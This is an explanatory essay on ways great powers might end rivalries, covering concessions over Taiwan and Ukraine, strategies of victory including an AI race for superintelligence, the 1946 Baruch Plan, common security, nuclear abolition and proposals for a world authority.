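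Beijing's promises have been less credible since 2020, when it imposed a national security law on Hong Kong despite promising the city wide autonomy until 2047. Taiwan could keep its own army as a safeguard, which Beijing offered to allow in 1981. But a 2022 Chinese government policy paper left out an earlier promise not to station troops on the island after unification.

### Do concessions invite further demands?

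*Accommodation* (Graefrath 2026), written for Defense Priorities, a Washington institute that favours military restraint, argues that concessions make sense when a rival's aims are limited and the dispute is vital to the rival but not to the United States. In such cases a threat to fight is also hard to believe. Opponents have argued since 1938 that concessions encourage aggressors. At Munich that year, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and within six months he occupied the rest of the Czech lands. Graefrath answers that few states have ambitions as unlimited as Hitler's.

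Whether to concede depends on how likely the rival is to want more. If standing firm carries a 10% chance of war, and conceding carries a 40% chance with an expansionist rival but no chance with one whose aims are limited, then conceding is safer as long as the probability that the rival is expansionist is below 25%. Both kinds of rival have existed. Britain's concessions to the United States after 1895, for example, led to a lasting friendship.

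What a state concedes also matters, because giving up some territory makes the other side's next demand easier to enforce. Fearon gives the example of Finland in 1939, when Stalin asked for a few small islands that he thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they feared he would use the islands to press for more, and the Soviet Union attacked. Similarly, the part of Czechoslovakia that Hitler took at Munich contained the country's border fortifications.

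Graefrath believes that China's aims probably stop at Taiwan and that taking the island would do little to help China expand further. But he argues that China needs Taiwan for unhindered access to the western Pacific, which would surely help its navy in later disputes. He would prefer the United States to renounce any intention of defending Taiwan but keep arming and training Taiwan's forces. That would make an American war with China less likely, but could make an invasion more likely, which would harm Taiwan's 23 million people. In *How to Avoid War Over Taiwan*, McFaul (2026) wants the United States to strengthen deterrence and keep refusing to say whether it would fight.

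Graefrath says that Russia's aims are specific to Ukraine, but the demands Moscow published in December 2021 suggest that they are broader. According to *Putin’s Ukraine peace plan* (Averre, 2026), the demands included returning NATO's deployments in eastern Europe to their level of May 1997, before Poland or the Baltic states had joined. The Western powers refused the main demands, and Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

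In November 2026 Putin told American envoys that the border must put the whole of four Ukrainian regions inside Russia, including land his army has not captured. Graefrath's proposal to freeze the front line would not satisfy that demand. But Russia increased its demands after a refusal and nearly five years of war, so the increase isn't evidence that concessions lead it to ask for more. Its terms still show that Moscow's aims were never confined to Ukraine, which weakens the case for expecting it to stop there.

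### The case for victory

If a rival's aims are unlimited, a settlement only gives it time to get stronger. Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in President Trump's first term, and the former congressman Mike Gallagher argued in *No Substitute for Victory* (2024) that the United States should win its competition with China instead of managing it. In their view, China's leaders are already waging a cold war and treat American restraint as an opportunity. They called for military spending of 4% or 5% of national output and less Western money and technology for China. Victory, for them, would mean that China's rulers gave up trying to prevail over the United States and its friends, and that the Chinese people looked for a way of governing that did not rely on repression.

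Pottinger and Gallagher did not propose to overthrow the Chinese government by force. Critics such as Rush Doshi, who had worked on China policy for President Biden, replied that openly hoping for that government's end would convince Chinese leaders that they were fighting for survival.

In Situational Awareness, a series of essays from 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would compress decades of military progress into a few years. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with better weapons defeated Iraq's large army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and killed at least 20,000. He thinks a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and could even allow the side ahead to find and destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons.

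He believes that losing such a race would be a catastrophe. Past dictators had to fear coups and revolts, but one with robot police and soldiers programmed to obey would not, so the dictatorship could last indefinitely. He thinks a close race would also be dangerous, because neither side could pause to make its systems safe without risking falling behind. A two-year lead would leave time for such a pause, but a two-month lead would not. By late 2026 the best Chinese models that anyone could download were only months behind the leading American ones, which is closer to the narrow lead he feared than to the long one he wanted.

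Aschenbrenner considers a treaty unrealistic because a country could gain too much by cheating. When the superpowers limited nuclear weapons in the 1980s, each kept thousands, so neither would have gained anything by secretly building a few more. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, one secret programme would be enough to win. He would offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win. China would accept limits on dangerous technology, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

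Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, described a similar bargain in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would build powerful AI first and restrict its rivals' access to chips. It would then share the benefits with any country that supported it, until its remaining opponents saw they would do better to give up the contest. In January 2025 he and Pottinger co-wrote an article calling for strict controls on chip exports.

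| Proposal | Source of superiority | How the rivalry ends |
|---|---|---|
| Pottinger and Gallagher | Stronger armed forces and economic pressure | China's rulers give up, and its people seek a different kind of government |
| Aschenbrenner | A lead of about two years in superintelligence | China accepts a deal that leaves its government in place |
| Amodei | A coalition's lead in AI and control of chips | Opponents drop out in order to share the benefits |

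In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei still argues for keeping advanced chips from China and giving democracies AI for their defence. But he adds a warning that democratic governments and AI companies might also misuse powerful AI, and says democracies should not use it in ways that would make them more like their autocratic rivals. His warning partly answers the objection in *The Manhattan Trap* that the few people controlling such a system could turn it against their own country, but it relies on those people to limit themselves.

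*'The Rivalry Peril' with Van Jackson and Michael Brenes* (McBrien, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) discusses the broader objection that great-power competition is already threatening peace and weakening democracy.

### Would the losing side wait?

A state that expects to lose for good has a reason to attack while it still can. Aschenbrenner admits this and expects "tremendous" incentives for a first strike, with a limited period in which rivals could disable the leader's data centres before falling permanently behind. But he thinks a large lead would make them negotiate instead, because they would know they could not win.

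Whether rival states would negotiate depends on how much they trusted the winner. Consider a state that values its independence at 100 and subjugation at zero. It thinks an attack on the leader's data centres has a 60% chance of preserving its independence but would bring losses of 20, so attacking is worth 60 minus 20, or 40. It will wait only if it thinks the winner is more than 40% likely to keep its promise not to interfere. This is a commitment problem, and a bigger lead makes it worse because nobody could punish such a dominant winner for breaking its promise.

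The American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 is the nearest precedent, and each side can cite it. The United States did not launch a preventive war, although some people wanted to exploit its advantage. Bertrand Russell, for example, suggested threatening Moscow with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy. But the monopoly did not make the Soviet Union accept American terms. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948 and tested a bomb in 1949. Aschenbrenner could answer that the American lead was not decisive, since the United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948.

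Supporters of victory can also cite the end of the Cold War, when a declining Soviet Union gave up the contest without a major war. It still had thousands of nuclear weapons, so Gorbachev could make concessions without putting his country at the mercy of the United States. Pottinger and Gallagher's strategy would leave China with the same protection. Aschenbrenner's version of superiority would remove it, giving China a much stronger reason to attack first. If Fearon is right that even very advanced AI couldn't reliably destroy a well-prepared arsenal, the danger of preventive war is smaller, but decisive victory is unattainable.

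### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior official at the State Department, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, had concluded that inspections alone would fail. A country with its own reactors and enrichment plants would always be close to a bomb, and inspectors would have to guess its intentions. The committee wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. That would make inspection much easier, because any such plant run by a government would break the rules, whatever its purpose. The authority would spread its plants across many countries so that no state could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its own territory.

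The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added that violators must be punished and that no great power could use its veto to protect them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months. In December a UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because it could not work without Soviet consent.

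Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required Soviet leaders to open their country to outsiders and stop their bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Stalin might have refused any plan, since he had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb the previous August. He would also have found it hard to trust the authority in Baruch's plan, because the United States and its friends held most of the votes at the UN.

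### Common security and abolition

An international commission led by Olof Palme, a former Swedish prime minister, argued in its report *Common Security* (1982) that nuclear-armed states can't make themselves safe at each other's expense, because a state that feels threatened will respond in ways that endanger both, and that they therefore have to plan their security together. Among other steps, the commission proposed removing short-range nuclear weapons from a strip of central Europe extending perhaps 150 kilometres on each side of the dividing line between East and West. Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet adviser on American affairs, was a member of the commission. Gorbachev later took up the idea of common security.

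BASIC's *The evolving security architecture in Europe* (2026), from a British think tank, concludes that the post-Cold War order failed to provide common security. Governments still talk about common security. China-US Focus' *Reframing Common Security* offers a Chinese version for Ukraine, in which step-by-step talks lead to a new regional framework. But the principle doesn't settle what to do when two states' fears conflict. Russia has invoked a similar idea to demand a say over which alliances its neighbours join, while those neighbours want to join alliances because they fear Russia.

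Supporters of nuclear abolition want to eliminate nuclear weapons regardless of relations between the great powers. In July 2017, 122 countries voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans making, testing, possessing or threatening to use them. It took effect in January 2021, and more than 70 countries have joined, none of them nuclear-armed. A nuclear-armed state could destroy its weapons and then join, or join first and destroy them under an agreed plan, normally within ten years.

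Schelling argued in *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009) that abolition could make crises more dangerous. Countries would still know how to build the bomb, and many would prepare to rebuild it quickly. In a serious dispute, each side would fear that the other had already started, and the first to finish could destroy its enemy's factories. Small violations would also matter more, because ten hidden warheads could be decisive if everyone else has none but change little between states with 1,500 each.

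In *The Abolition* (1984), the American writer Jonathan Schell treated the ability to rebuild nuclear weapons after abolishing them as an advantage. Any state that cheated would know that its victim could rearm, so deterrence would continue without finished weapons. Leaders would have weeks to think instead of minutes, so a false alarm could not start a nuclear war within the hour. The scheme depends on the victim's factories surviving long enough to be used. Rivals would therefore have to protect their means of rearming as carefully as they now protect submarines, while still letting inspectors in.

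### A world authority

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that humanity may eventually need stronger institutions than any treaty provides. He calls a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level a "singleton". The agency could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a powerful AI, as long as it could prevent threats to its own supremacy and solve problems that require everyone to cooperate.

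In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers inventions that would probably devastate civilisation under present political arrangements. Some would let small groups kill millions, and preventing this might require very close surveillance of everyone. Others would tempt powerful states to strike first. Only the second kind is a problem of great-power rivalry. To address it, he suggests effective global governance, which would not necessarily require such surveillance.

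The American political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Bounding Power* (2007) that people need protection from governments as well as from war, so he objects to both a world state and anarchy. He proposes that when states can easily destroy each other, they should join institutions that restrain all of them without creating a central ruler. His model is the early United States, whose members shared a constitution but kept their own militias. That arrangement lasted from 1787 until 1861, when it broke down in a civil war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers. Deudney's restraints would also leave nuclear-armed states able to fight each other if they came into conflict.

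A central authority strong enough to prevent such a breakdown could become a tyranny. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan points out that rival states have helped bring down dictatorships by defeating them in war or by showing their subjects a better life elsewhere. A world dictatorship would have no rivals. Einstein, who supported world government, wrote in 1945 that he feared its tyranny but feared another war more.

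The risk of permanent tyranny accumulates by the same formula as the risk of nuclear war. An authority with a 0.2% chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny would have an 18% chance of doing so within a century. Limiting its powers, for example by giving it control over nuclear material but no army, would lower this risk but also make it harder for the authority to stop a great power that decided to rearm.

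### What states would have to believe

| Route | What states would have to believe about one another |
|---|---|
| Settlement | The rival wants particular things and will stop once it has them |
| Victory | The losing side won't attack in time to prevent defeat, and the winner will keep its promises |
| Common institutions | No rival can secretly keep enough weapons to matter, or take control of the institution |

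States can take small steps to test whether a rival will honor a settlement. Britain and the United States began with their easier disputes, so either could have stopped without losing much if the other had kept asking for more. Arms inspections can also start small, with governments opening a few sites before they destroy any weapons. The final reductions are harder because a hidden stockpile would matter most then.

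If one side won by decisive superiority, the losing side could not run such a test, because it would learn whether the winner keeps its promises only after it could no longer resist.
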